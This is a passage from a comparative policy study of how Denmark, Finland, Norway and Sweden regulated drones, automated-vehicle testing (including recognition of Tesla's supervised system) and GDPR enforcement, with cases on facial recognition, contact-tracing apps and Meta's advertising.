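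The data protection authority, the parliamentary ombudsman, the Chancellor of Justice and the bar association all objected that the exemption weakened privacy. The armed forces worried about the protection of sensitive sites. The law faculty board at Stockholm University found the proposal too poorly prepared to legislate on (Stockholms universitet, *Remiss*, 2017). These bodies had no vote, and no party in parliament's justice committee opposed the exemption itself (Justitieutskottet, *Kameraövervakningslagen och möjligheterna att använda drönare*, 2017). The Sweden Democrats wanted to extend it to public authorities, and four centre-right parties asked for further proposals to protect privacy. The exemption took effect on 1 August 2017, a little over nine months after the judgment.

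Inherited law therefore explains why Sweden suddenly had the strictest camera rule of the four, but it wasn't enough to keep the rule in place. Once people notice what an old rule does, its age is a poor guide to how long it will last. Norway's ban on egg donation survived for years because the government needed a party that wanted to keep it. The Swedish permit had critics on both the left and the right, an organised industry stood to lose much from it, and no party was willing to defend it.

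The repeal also made less difference than its speed suggests. Fastighetstidningen reported that a government inquiry proposed ending the camera permit for all private users from 25 May 2018, so the special exemption brought the change forward by about ten months.

### Regulation 2019/947

The European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2019/947 in May 2019. It sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. European and other aviation authorities had been developing this risk-based approach together in an expert group called JARUS. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, had already published a draft with the same categories in August 2016, and a Finnish official's slides from that September name JARUS as the background to it (Hannola, 2016).

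- **Open** covers low-risk flights with a drone of under 25 kilograms that stays within the pilot's sight, below 120 metres and away from crowds. These flights need no permission. The operator has to register if the drone weighs 250 grams or more, or has a camera and isn't a toy, and the pilot of most drones above that weight must pass an online test.
- **Specific** covers flights that break one of those limits, such as inspecting a long power line out of the pilot's sight. The operator assesses the risks and asks the national aviation authority for an authorisation. For some standard types of flight a declaration is enough.
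- **Certified** covers the riskiest flights, such as carrying passengers. The requirements resemble those for piloted aircraft.

The regulation drops the distinction between work and leisure that was central to the Danish, Finnish and Norwegian rules. A wedding photographer and a hobbyist flying the same drone in the same place now have the same duties.

Norway takes part in EASA without a vote. It wrote the regulation into national law, and its new rules applied from 1 January 2021, one day after the EU's. *Fly drones safely*, a leaflet from the aviation authority, Luftfartstilsynet, summarises them. Norway had objected strongly to common rules on GM food but not to those on drones, and its authority had already been working towards rules like those of other countries.

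### What stayed national

EU aviation law explicitly lets countries set conditions on drone flights for reasons such as public security and privacy. The 2019 regulation also leaves several safety decisions to them.

Each country decides where drones may fly and can close an area on grounds of safety, security, privacy or the environment. Finland, for example, still restricts flights by government decree. The minimum age for pilots is 16, but a country may lower it to 12 in the open category and 14 in the specific category. Norway has kept 16, with exceptions for toys and for flying at model clubs with an older pilot. Other laws still govern photography. Sweden requires permission to distribute some aerial images, for reasons of national defence, and data protection law applies to pictures of identifiable people. The regulation does not cover police, customs, rescue or military flights, so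 Finland wrote separate rules for them, Traficom's *Statlig obemannad luftfart* (2021).

National authorities are also responsible for applying the common rules. About three years after the rules took effect, Unmanned Airspace reported that Norway had granted 165 authorisations in the specific category, Sweden 101, Finland about 100 and Denmark 87. Relative to population, Norway had granted about three times as many as Sweden. The figures don't include the number of applications, so the difference may be due to higher demand in Norway rather than a more generous authority. Getting an authorisation could take up to five months.

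Many people also ignored the rules. Only 26 percent of Finnish drone users said they had registered as operators, and half said they knew the rules and had decided not to follow them. Finland had gone from a system it called Europe's most liberal to one that its agency, Traficom, described as stricter for operators, and this change may have made compliance worse. That is only a guess without similar surveys from the other three countries.

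### The drone sightings of September 2025

On the evening of 22 September 2025, drone sightings closed Copenhagen's airport for almost four hours and Oslo's for about three. More sightings followed at Danish airports and military sites. Denmark then banned all civil drone flights from 29 September to 3 October, the week European leaders met in Copenhagen. The transport ministry said the ban would keep the authorities from confusing lawful drones with hostile ones. Military, police and emergency flights could continue. Offenders risked a fine or up to two years in prison.

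Norway, Sweden and Finland did not impose nationwide bans that autumn, although Norway had closed its main airport on the same night as Denmark and people had reported drones near a Swedish naval base. Sweden lent Denmark anti-drone equipment instead. All four countries had the same regulation and part of the same problem, but only Denmark grounded every private drone. The most likely reasons are the summit and the larger number of Danish sightings, since Denmark lifted the ban as soon as the week was over. A shared safety law evidently doesn't lead countries to respond to a security threat in the same way, because it leaves that decision to each government.

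### Would the rules have converged anyway?

The four countries' rules were already converging before the EU regulation applied. In 2016, Denmark replaced case-by-case exemptions for flights in towns with standard requirements. In February 2018, Sweden dropped its permit requirement for drones under 7 kilograms flown within sight and introduced categories based on weight and line of sight (Vesvre, 2018, *Svenska regler för obemannade luftfartyg från 1 feb 2018*). By then all four had lighter rules for small drones than for large ones, though none had been legally obliged to adopt them.

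The EU law may still have caused some of this movement, because every authority could read EASA's draft from August 2016 onwards. Villadsen and colleagues found that the draft largely matched the Danish rules. The draft and the national rules also came out of the same expert discussions, so influence probably ran in both directions. Finland is the exception, since its 2015 regulation came before the draft and its agency said it had borrowed little.

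The details are better evidence of what the regulation itself did. Finland's height limit fell from 150 metres to 120. Denmark had to give up a rulebook that treated paid and recreational flights differently. It seems unlikely that Finland, which was proud of its light rules, would have tightened them on its own, or that all four countries would have chosen the same test, weight limits and categories within a day of one another. The regulation also had little effect on subjects it doesn't cover, as the events of 2025 show. The environmental study by Holzinger and colleagues also linked binding law to closer agreement on details.

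I estimate that the countries would have reached roughly similar drone rules without the EU, but later and with different limits. The comparison can't prove this, because no fifth Nordic country stayed outside the common rules long enough to serve as a control.

The record for this case is as follows.

- Layers: all four before 2021. The first drone rules came between 2004 and 2016, and their content ranged from Finland's notification to Sweden's double permit. Application still differs, as do flight zones and security measures.
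- Duration: Sweden's camera permit for private drone users lasted a little over nine months after the judgment. The main differences in safety rules lasted until the end of 2020.
- What ended it: a vote in the Swedish parliament ended the camera permit, and Regulation 2019/947 ended most differences in safety rules.
- Driver: binding common law for the details of the safety rules, with communication between aviation authorities a likely cause of the earlier convergence. Inherited law, as a court interpreted it, for the Swedish permit, and economic interests for its removal, with direct evidence in the government's bill. For Denmark's 2025 ban, a security threat during a summit, which was not among the six candidate drivers.

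## Automated driving, where the same treaties led to different testing laws

The EU replaced national drone rules with one regulation, but it has no equivalent law on who is responsible for a self-driving car. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden have joined the same UN treaty on road traffic and apply the same UN technical rules and EU approval system for new cars. Denmark, Norway and Sweden nevertheless introduced special rules for testing automated vehicles on public roads in 2017 and 2018, while Finland relied on its existing laws.

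Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. The legal disputes concern the middle levels.

- **Level 2:** the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout.
- **Level 3:** the system watches the road, and the driver has to take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the system needs nobody to take over, but works only in set conditions, such as on one bus route.

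The scale has no legal force. Testing laws mostly concern levels 3 and 4, while Tesla's supervised system, which the Nordic authorities disagreed about in 2026, is level 2.

### A treaty that requires a driver

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968) requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. It defines a driver as any person who drives and does not specify where that person has to be.

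Suppose a small bus drives itself around a hospital site while an employee watches it on a screen two kilometres away. If the driver is the person at the wheel, the bus has no driver and is illegal. If the driver is whoever can stop the bus, it is the employee. If the driver is whoever switched the system on, it may be a technician who is no longer on duty. The convention's text does not settle which definition applies, so each country had to decide for itself.

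Finland's Road Traffic Act also requires a driver but doesn't specify where the driver must be, and the authorities accept a driver outside the vehicle. Swedish law doesn't define "driver". According to the law firm CMS's guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Sweden*, Supreme Court rulings from 1936 and 1950 suggest that a driver is a human who has some control over the vehicle or sets it in motion.

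An amendment in force since 2022 treats the requirement as met when an automated system complies with technical rules and with national law on its use. This removed an obstacle that all the countries shared, but the amendment applies only within the territory of the country concerned. *Inriktning för en svensk regelmodell för automatiserad körning* (Lundahl, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), a report by two research institutes for the Swedish Transport Agency, points out that a country can add its own conditions or refuse automated driving altogether. It also cites the British law commissions' conclusion that the legal status of the person in the car may vary from country to country.

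The technical rules leave countries less room to differ. Under EU type approval, one country's authority tests a type of car against common requirements, many of them UN regulations, and the approval is then valid in every member state. For fully automated vehicles, the EU has so far adopted rules only for small series, and each approval covers only particular uses and routes. In March 2026, Lundahl and colleagues knew of no vehicle in Europe with such an approval. They expected rules for unlimited series by 2027. But type approval decides only whether a vehicle may go on the market, so national law must still settle matters such as who pays the fine when an automated vehicle runs a red light.

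### How each country allowed road tests

Finland and Sweden are the closest pair. The table draws on the *Finland* and *Sweden* entries, last updated in 2024, on Connected Automated Driving, a European information site about automated driving.

| | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Existing Road Traffic Act and Vehicles Act | Ordinance of 2017 on trials with automated vehicles |
| Who decides | Traficom, the transport agency | Swedish Transport Agency |
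| Driver | Required, but may be outside the vehicle | Required for cars, lorries and buses, in or outside the vehicle |
| Who is responsible | The driver, with all the usual duties | Whoever activates the system, until it is switched off |
| Who shows that the test is safe | The applicant | The applicant |
| Time to a permit | A few weeks | Three to six months |
| Fee | 230 euros | 140 euros an hour |
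| Permit from another country | Accepted | Not accepted |

The two countries have different kinds of law but similar requirements. Both require a human driver, though not necessarily in the driver's seat, and rely on the applicant's own risk assessment. They differ much more in how they apply these requirements, since a Swedish permit takes months to get. Patrik Sveder of the Swedish Transport Agency told Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, that following the ordinance isn't enough. Applicants also have to show that the vehicle meets every other Swedish road safety rule, which is hard for a company from outside the field.

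Finland's permit is a test-plate certificate. Companies already used these plates to move unregistered vehicles and try out new products, so automated cars could go on the road under a procedure designed for other purposes. The procedure has since become more demanding. The revised Vehicles Act requires applicants to describe their systems, drivers, test areas and safety plans, and Traficom can stop a test that departs from the application, according to *Testing automated vehicles in Finland* (Jälkö, 2023), a set of slides by a Traficom adviser. Jälkö still listed the question "Who is the driver?" among the next steps.

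Norway passed an Act on testing self-driving vehicles in December 2017, and it took effect in January 2018. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration grants test permits and can approve trials with no driver in the vehicle. *Driverless, not thoughtless* (2026) examines the policy-making that led to the Act, the Act's text, and interviews about the first trial under it. It finds a two-stage strategy in which companies and public bodies first run trials and the state later writes permanent rules.

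The study objects that this uses trials to find out whether the technology works and leaves the debate about what the country wants from it until afterwards, when the two questions belong together. Someone has to choose which vehicles to test, where and for whom, and those choices already favour one kind of transport over another. The argument builds on the British scholar David Collingridge's "dilemma of control", which holds that a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown but hard to change once people depend on it. The study therefore recommends that governments remain able to revise their aims as well as individual decisions. Its criticism would apply equally to the Swedish ordinance and the Danish trial scheme, because they too allowed trials before parliament had decided on ordinary use.

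Denmark's scheme also dates from 2017, and its safety checks involve outside assessors. Politicians originally had an unusually direct role. According to Setterwalls' *The Automotive Industry in the Nordics*, a legal overview by four Nordic law firms, parliament's transport committee was involved in each licence and every trial needed its own executive order. By a 2022 review, Denmark had hosted four trials, fewer than expected, all with slow shuttle buses on known routes. It has since dropped the executive orders and the committee's involvement, and applications now go to the Danish Road Traffic Authority.

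### Why the testing laws differed

Lisa Hansson's *Regulatory governance in emerging technologies* (2020) compares how Sweden and Norway developed their testing rules. Hansson found that external pressure shaped both sets of rules and that international conventions influenced their design. Both allowed some flexibility, but specific restrictions may have held back more advanced experiments.

This explains the similarities well. Car makers and technology companies were looking for places to test, other governments were writing rules, and both countries had to provide for a driver somewhere. It can't explain why the rules differed, because Sweden and Norway faced the same treaties and much the same pressure. Finland faced them too but wrote no special testing law, so outside pressure alone doesn't produce a new statute.

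There is little sign that lobbying by Sweden's car industry made the country's rules generous, though it may have affected whether the government acted. Sweden has large car and truck makers, while Denmark supplies parts but builds no cars, so we would expect Sweden to be the most permissive of the four countries. Swedish industry may have helped to get an ordinance early, but permits took longer than in Finland, and by March 2026 Sweden still had no law on ordinary commercial use, despite proposals in 2018, 2021 and 2023.

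Another explanation is legal tradition. Hansson notes that some countries regard automated vehicles as prohibited unless a rule allows them, while others allow whatever no rule prohibits. Finland seems to belong to the second group. However, CMS finds no explicit Swedish ban on automated vehicles either, provided they have type approval, and Swedish law, like Finnish law, did not specify where a driver must sit. The two countries therefore responded differently to similar gaps in the law. Finland could do without a new statute partly because of its existing law, but its officials also had to be willing to interpret that law as allowing automated vehicles.

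Ministries' wish to attract trials may explain that willingness. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of connected and automated vehicle technology* (Mladenović, Stead and colleagues, 2020) compares eleven Finnish policy documents from 2013 to 2019 with British and German ones. The Finnish documents present economic growth through new technology as necessary for national survival, and automated vehicles as one possible source of that growth. The British and German documents also present automated vehicles as a source of growth, but stress technological leadership more than survival. If most governments want trials, that wish can't explain much of the difference between them. Denmark designed its scheme to encourage innovation, yet got only four trials in about five years.

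Differences in who approves trials fit the Danish case better. In Finland, a company dealt with one agency for a few weeks, while in Denmark it also had to wait for politicians to decide. Denmark later removed that step, which suggests that the authorities saw it as a burden. The evidence is still thin, because the number of trials depends on how many companies applied, and Denmark has no domestic carmaker that could apply.

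### From trials to paid services

Germany, France and the United Kingdom have gone further than the Nordic countries. Lundahl and colleagues describe three ways of assigning responsibility when no human is driving.

- Germany has allowed level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021. A trained "technical supervisor" elsewhere can switch off the system or approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle then carries out itself.
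- In France, a 2021 law frees the driver from criminal liability while the system is active. The manufacturer can be prosecuted if a fault injures someone, and pays most traffic fines.
- The United Kingdom's 2024 Act makes a licensed company responsible for how an approved vehicle drives, and requires a licensed operator where nobody on board can take over.

Sweden has been trying to write such a law for longer than any of its neighbours. An inquiry appointed in 2015 produced the testing ordinance and then, in 2018, a proposal for general use. After consultation, the government chose to study liability further instead of sending a bill to parliament. A revised proposal in 2021 introduced a "driver in readiness", who would have to respond when the system needed help but would not be responsible for how it drove. The vehicle's owner would be liable for traffic offences, except those caused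 by system faults outside the owner's control.

Lundahl and colleagues consider these proposals still largely sound. They identify uncertainty about responsibility as the main barrier to selling automated vehicles in Sweden, and most of their interviewees thought companies would stay away without clear rules. But while companies stay away, a government has little reason to hurry. A new Swedish law takes an estimated two to three years, so Sweden is unlikely to have one ready when the EU rules for unlimited series arrive.

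The other three countries had not settled the question either. Norway had begun work on traffic and liability rules, the second stage of its strategy, but had not yet changed them. For Denmark, Setterwalls describes only the trial scheme. Finland offers something close to a limited commercial permit, an exemption of up to four years for public transport vehicles travelling at up to 30 km/h on planned routes. Its government is also working on legislation on who is responsible when advanced driver assistance is in use, and Traficom expects self-driving vehicles could appear on Finnish roads as early as 2028.

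### One Dutch approval, four responses

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) tested how far the Nordic countries trust another country's approval. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary roads without the driver's hands on the wheel, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted it provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than eighteen months of tests on its own track and on public roads.

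An approval from one member state is normally enough for the whole EU. But Tesla's system doesn't fit the existing requirements, so Tesla had to use a procedure for new technology (Traficom, 2026).

1. The manufacturer shows that the system is at least as safe as the current rules require, and one country's authority grants an approval that is valid only there.
2. Any other member state may recognise the approval on its own territory.
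3. A committee of all the member states votes on whether to authorise it for the whole EU. Approval takes at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 percent of the population.
4. If the vote succeeds, the Commission adapts the general rules, which takes about two years, and every manufacturer can then use the same technology.

If the vote fails, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and the national recognitions end too. The second step gives each country a choice it does not have under ordinary type approval. All the authorities could examine the same car and the same Dutch assessment.

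On 9 June, Denmark became the first Nordic country to recognise the approval. It had earlier raised objections along with Sweden, Finland and Norway, according to the electric vehicle news site Electrek. Tanja Skyum-Nielsen of the Danish Road Traffic Authority told the Norwegian news agency NTB that the system improves road safety as other driver assistance does, and that the driver is always fully responsible (Tu.no, *Danmark godkjenner Tesla-selvkjøring*, 2026).

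The Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the state's roads, objected to a Tesla setting that let the driver choose a speed up to 50 percent above the limit. In a letter of 30 April obtained by Reuters, it urged the EU committee to vote no unless Tesla removed the feature. Mannes and Roy's *Sweden may oppose Tesla's supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* reports that the agency warned in the letter that systematic speeding by automated systems could undermine the law. The Danish authority responded to the same concern by saying that obeying the speed limit is the driver's job. The two authorities disagreed less about the facts than about whether a rule for drivers should also limit what a manufacturer may build.

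Finland spent seven months on the question. Traficom did not dispute the safety benefits and thought the system often made safer decisions than a person. It was concerned that when the system fails, a driver whose hands are off the wheel has to take hold of it again while it may be turning, perhaps on an icy road. Traficom also closely examined overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view. There was little pressure to decide quickly, because only about 6,500 cars in Finland could use the system, 0.24 percent of the cars on the road.

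Finland recognised the approval on 10 November, after Tesla had changed the product. A week earlier, the Dutch authority had accepted a cap of 10 percent above the speed limit, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). Any margin the driver selects now also returns to zero when the car restarts, and the product's name no longer mentions self-driving, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). The cap applies across Europe, including in Denmark, which had accepted the looser version. The timing suggests that the hesitant countries won a change for everyone, though Tesla requested it and no published decision ties it to their objections. The cap falls short of Sweden's demand for no speeding at all.

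Norway had been open to trials, and in 2025 Tesla obtained a two-year exemption to test the system on Norwegian roads, according to AmCham Norway's *Norway Approves Tesla’s FSD Testing on Public Roads; Potential for Europe-Wide Deployment*. But for customer approval, the authorities asked in April 2026 for proof that the system is safe in Nordic winters, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Norway Update* (2026). Norway has no vote in the EU committee, so it has to persuade others or wait.

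By 13 November, eleven countries allowed the system. *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries* (Herger, 2026) lists Denmark and Finland among them, but not Sweden or Norway. The Swedish government had meanwhile become more favourable to the system than its road administration was. In September the infrastructure minister, Andreas Carlson, wrote that EU-wide approval was the government's "starting point and ambition" (Alvarez, 2026, *Sweden signals it will vote yes on EU-wide FSD Supervised approval*).

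The EU vote had slipped from October to the winter. The eleven countries hold only a little over 15 percent of the EU's population (Loupia, 2026, *Tesla obtient un feu vert temporaire en Finlande*), so approval depends on most of the largest member states. Recognition doesn't guarantee a yes vote, since Finland has not committed to one.

Denmark moved first while Sweden held back, and the reasons their authorities gave explain this better than protection of domestic car makers does. The Danish authority relied on the driver's responsibility for obeying speed limits, while the Swedish road administration objected to the speeding function itself and wanted it removed. Sweden could also have been protecting its car makers, since Denmark has no car factories, but nothing in the Swedish letter suggests it, and Swedish manufacturers would gain access to the same technology about two years after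 a successful vote. This evidence comes from only one decision about one company's product.

The record for this case is as follows.

- Layers: all four. Finland had no special testing law when the other three wrote theirs, the rules on permits differed in content, and the time to a permit differed even where the requirements were similar. Recognition of the Dutch approval differed in timing and application.
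- Duration: the testing laws have differed since 2017. Denmark recognised Tesla's system five months before Finland, and Sweden and Norway had not done so by mid-November 2026.
- What ended it: nothing has ended it fully. Denmark simplified its procedure and Finland made its own more demanding, which brought them somewhat closer. An EU vote could settle Tesla's case, but the expected type-approval rules will leave liability to each country.
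- Driver: inherited law for Finland's test plates, together with officials willing to use it. External pressure and shared conventions for the similarities between Sweden and Norway. The authority that decides, for Denmark's few trials, although the evidence is thin. For the split over Tesla, the Danish and Swedish authorities' different views on whether a car may have a function for exceeding the speed limit, with direct evidence in their statements. A domestic car industry explains little.

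## Data protection, where one text is applied by different authorities

Each country could decide whether to recognise the Dutch approval of Tesla's system, but all of them must apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the common origin of thirty of the world's 172 national privacy laws. The GDPR took effect in Denmark, Finland and Sweden on 25 May 2018 and in Norway only eight weeks later, on 20 July. Norway has been much slower with the EU's 2003 regulation on GM food, which it has yet to adopt.

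Under the GDPR, an organisation that handles information about identifiable people needs one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent or a public task. It may not handle sensitive information, including face scans that identify someone, unless a further exception applies. An independent authority in each country deals with complaints and can reprimand an organisation, order changes or ban an activity. The highest fine for a company is 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

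The four countries still differ, partly because the GDPR leaves dozens of points to national law. Authorities also have to judge for themselves what is "necessary" or "proportionate" and which cases to pursue.

### Choices left to national law

The table shows what the four parliaments chose in the acts they passed alongside the GDPR, with one later Danish change.

| | Denmark | Finland | Norway | Sweden |
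|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at which a child can consent to online services | 13, then 15 from 2024 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Fines on public bodies | Up to 16 million kroner | None | Same limits as for companies | Up to 10 million kronor |
| Who sets a fine | A court | The data protection ombudsman and deputies, as a board | The authority | The authority |
| Journalism | Exempt from most of the rules | Exempt from most of the rules | Exempt from most of the rules | Constitution overrides the GDPR |

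The GDPR sets the age of consent for data processing at 16 but allows countries to lower it to 13. All four countries chose 13, so they had the same age limit for almost six years.

Danish legal tradition reserves punishment for the courts, and the GDPR makes an exception to its usual procedure for fines in Denmark and Estonia. The Danish authority, Datatilsynet, therefore investigates a company, reports it to the police and recommends an amount. Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and a court sets the fine. In 2019 the authority recommended a fine of 1.5 million kroner for a furniture company that had kept data on about 385,000 customers for too long. A court in Aarhus set the fine at 100,000 kroner in 2021. The prosecutors appealed, and the appeal court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to calculate such fines. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the maximum depends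 on the turnover of the whole corporate group. By then, Denmark's old rule that only courts may punish had delayed a final answer for more than five years.

Sweden's exception for publishers is wider than its neighbours'. The GDPR requires every country to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and Denmark, Finland and Norway did so in ordinary statutes. The Swedish data protection act does not apply where it would conflict with the Freedom of the Press Act or the Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression, both part of the constitution. Newspapers have this protection automatically. Other websites can get it by applying for a certificate and naming a responsible editor, and companies that sell people's addresses, ages and court records have done so. For years, people who wanted their details removed from such a site could expect little help from the Swedish data protection authority.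 Finland stopped a magazine publisher from releasing the tax data of 1.2 million people in bulk, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the ban in 2017.

The Swedish exception and the Swedish camera permit for drones are both inherited law. Parliament repealed the permit nine months after a court revealed its effect, but the exception is in the constitution, and changing that takes two votes with a general election in between. An inherited rule therefore lasts longer if it is hard to amend, even when it causes obvious problems.

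### Facial recognition in a school and at a stadium

In 2019, two Nordic data protection authorities reached opposite decisions on facial recognition within three months. On 24 May, the Danish authority allowed Brøndby, a football club outside Copenhagen, to scan the faces of fans arriving at its stadium. On 20 August, the Swedish authority fined the school board of Skellefteå, a town in the north, for scanning pupils' faces.

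The Swedish trial covered only 22 pupils for three weeks. A camera filmed them as they entered a classroom, and software compared the images with photographs taken in advance. The school board estimated that taking the register by hand took ten minutes a lesson and that the system would save the school 17,280 hours a year. It kept the data on a computer without an internet connection, in a locked cabinet, and obtained explicit consent from the pupils' guardians. The data protection authority, then called Datainspektionen and now IMY, learned of the trial from the media. In its decision, *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), it noted that the GDPR has no exemption for trials and rejected each of the board's justifications.

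1. **Consent.** Pupils depend on their school for grades and study grants, so the authority did not regard consent to a check on their attendance as freely given.
2. **A public task.** Schools have a legal duty to record attendance, but no law expressly allowed them to use sensitive data for it.
3. **An important public interest.** This is an exception to the ban on using sensitive data, and it has to rest on EU or national law. Swedish law gives public bodies three routes to it. One covers data that someone has submitted and that the law requires the body to process, another covers the handling of formal cases, and the last is not meant for routine work. Taking the register fitted none of them.

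The board also hadn't properly assessed the risks or consulted the authority beforehand. The authority fined it 200,000 kronor, 2 percent of the maximum for public bodies given in IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*. Finland's authority could not have fined a municipal school.

Brøndby relied on the same GDPR exception for an important public interest, but section 7(4) of the Danish act allows the authority itself to permit a private organisation to use sensitive data where such an interest makes it necessary. Datatilsynet's permit, *Tilladelse til behandling af biometriske data ved brug af automatisk ansigtsgenkendelse* (2019), bars the club from storing the face data of anyone who isn't on its list of banned fans and requires it to delete any face matches straight after the game. The club must also put up signs, encrypt the data, keep the cameras off the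 internet and ban people only on fair and proportionate grounds.

The facts of the two cases differed in ways that matter under the GDPR. Skellefteå scanned children who had to be there, to save time on taking attendance, which a teacher could do by reading out names. Brøndby scanned people who had chosen to attend a match, to keep out those it had banned for breaking the rules. The number of people affected doesn't explain the decisions, since a football crowd is much larger than a class of 22.

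National law also differed. The Swedish routes apply to public bodies, and Sweden's act had no general equivalent of the Danish permit, so a Swedish club could not simply have applied to its authority as Brøndby did.

These two differences leave little for the authorities' attitudes to explain. The Swedish authority has accepted cameras in a school for a stronger reason, finding daytime filming justified to prevent fires at a Stockholm school with about fifty cameras, according to EDPB's *Camera surveillance during daytime is justified at Swedish school to prevent fires*. The Danish authority has also been strict with schools, and in 2022 it banned the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's laptops and software in them.

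Still, Danish practice has moved further from Sweden's since 2019. Datatilsynet's *Brøndby IF har fået lov til udvidet brug af ansigtsgenkendelse* (2023) allowed the club to use its facial recognition system at away matches and to register offenders from camera images. FC Copenhagen got its own permit in January 2025 and identified 44 offenders in six months. Later that year the authority extended permission to all twelve clubs in the top division, according to Viaplay's *Superligaklubber får grønt lys til ansigtsgenkendelse*. A permit system makes such growth easy, because each new club can point to the last one. But the authority still applied a limit, refusing the second division because it did not consider the scans necessary there for an important public interest.

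### Contact-tracing apps in 2020

Norway released one of the first Covid contact-tracing apps, Smittestopp, on 16 April 2020. It used GPS and Bluetooth to record where people went and whom they met, and stored the data in a central database for 30 days. Healthcare IT News' *Norway contact tracing app temporarily banned* reports 1.6 million downloads but fewer than 600,000 active users by 3 June, about 11 percent of the population.

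According to *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem*, a government-appointed expert group that examined the source code recommended changes, parliament demanded changes, and Amnesty International called the app highly invasive. On 12 June the data protection authority notified the Norwegian Institute of Public Health that it intended to ban the app's data collection temporarily. It considered the intrusion disproportionate given how few people were infected and the design the institute had chosen. Three days later the institute announced that it would stop collecting data and delete what it had, but complained in *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* that this would weaken preparedness and control over the spread of the virus. The authority formally imposed the ban in July.

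Denmark launched its app that June and Finland in August, and neither had the same outcome. Both used a decentralised design, with no central database of who met whom or where. Phones near each other swap random codes over Bluetooth and store them. If a user tests positive, that user's codes go to a server, and every other phone downloads them and checks for a match itself.

The authorities were judging different products, so the difference in outcome is little evidence of how the authorities themselves differed. It owes more to timing. On 20 May, five weeks after Norway's launch, Apple and Google released the software that the Danish and Finnish apps relied on, and barred apps that used it from collecting location data. Norway's health ministry commissioned a replacement in October, and the new app, launched on 21 December, used the same decentralised approach. The three countries ended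 up with much the same design. The GDPR pushed in that direction, and the Norwegian authority's ban removed the alternative, but two American companies set the details. This resembles the de facto Brussels effect, except that the companies set the standard as well as spreading it.

Sweden launched no tracing app because its health authorities saw less use for one. Its data protection authority therefore had nothing to approve or ban. A comparison of how strictly the four countries applied the GDPR to tracing apps would have to leave Sweden out, although its residents had the least tracking.

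### Meta's advertising and Norway's daily fine

The case of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, comes closest to a controlled comparison because the company, its services and the legal question were the same in all four countries.

The dispute was over behavioural advertising, in which a company chooses ads by tracking what people do online. Meta's European headquarters are in Ireland, so the Irish authority takes the lead on complaints about it from anywhere in the EEA. Other national authorities can object to Ireland's draft decisions but don't normally act alone. According to ITPro's *Meta faces $100,000 daily fine for harvesting user data to power ads*, Ireland had already fined Meta 390 million euros over the legal ground for its ads. Meta changed the ground it relied on but kept showing the ads, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in early July 2023.

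Norway's authority then used an urgency procedure, which allows an authority other than the lead one to intervene directly in exceptional cases (Barczentewicz, 2023, *Norwegian Decision Banning Behavioral Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*).

1. On 14 July 2023 the authority banned behavioural advertising to users in Norway for three months, unless Meta had their consent.
2. On 7 August it announced a fine of 1 million kroner a day, starting a week later and ending on 3 November at the latest. That would come to 82 million kroner.
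3. On 6 September the Oslo District Court rejected Meta's request to suspend the ban, according to JURIST's *Norway court upholds ban on Meta Platforms’ behavioral marketing* (2023).
4. Norway asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities meet, for a permanent measure. The EDPB's *Hurtig bindende afgørelse 01/2023* (2023), adopted on 27 October, required Ireland to extend the ban to the whole EEA.

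The ban lasted, but the daily fine did not, because Norway's Privacy Appeals Board decided in June 2024 that the authority had no power to impose daily fines in cross-border cases (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued Privacy Board ruling stating that DPA cannot impose daily fines*). The daily fine isn't part of the GDPR. *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapportar for 2025*, a 2026 report to parliament from Norway's digitalisation ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet), calls it a specifically Norwegian tool. The state paid 3.8 million kroner towards Meta's legal costs, which used up almost three-fifths of the appeals board's budget for 2025.

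Denmark, Finland and Sweden could also have used the urgency procedure but did not. Differences in facts or national law can't explain this, because the ban itself rested on the GDPR alone. The most likely reason is the Norwegian authority's priorities. The ministry's report describes the authority as especially concerned with whether the big platforms handle data lawfully, and as active in the EDPB. Although it has no vote there, it prompted a decision that bound the whole EEA.

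The other three authorities did not necessarily disagree with Norway. Once Norway had asked for an EEA-wide measure, they had little to gain from parallel bans. The four countries differed on Meta for about three and a half months, until the common procedure aligned them again. No such alignment happened with facial recognition, because a school register in Skellefteå and a stadium gate in Brøndby are domestic matters that other countries' authorities have no right to contest.

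### Counting cases, staff and fines

People often compare data protection authorities by the number and size of their fines. Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, publishes enough detail to show why this is risky. The figures below come from its *Årsrapport for 2025*.

| Norwegian authority | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, including part-time students | 68 | 68 | 69 | 65 |
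| New cases | 3,519 | 4,204 | 4,736 | 5,532 |
| Complaints from individuals | 597 | 591 | 902 | 1,848 |
| Corrective measures and sanctions | 54 | 42 | 44 | 36 |
| Inspections | 28 | 119 | 18 | 55 |

In Norway, complaints tripled in three years while sanctions fell by a third. The authority says it avoided sanctions where it could because they take a lot of work, so the fall need not mean that organisations were behaving better or that the authority had become more lenient. In another 132 decisions in 2025, it found a breach of the rules and imposed nothing. It issued two fines that year, compared with five in 2024.

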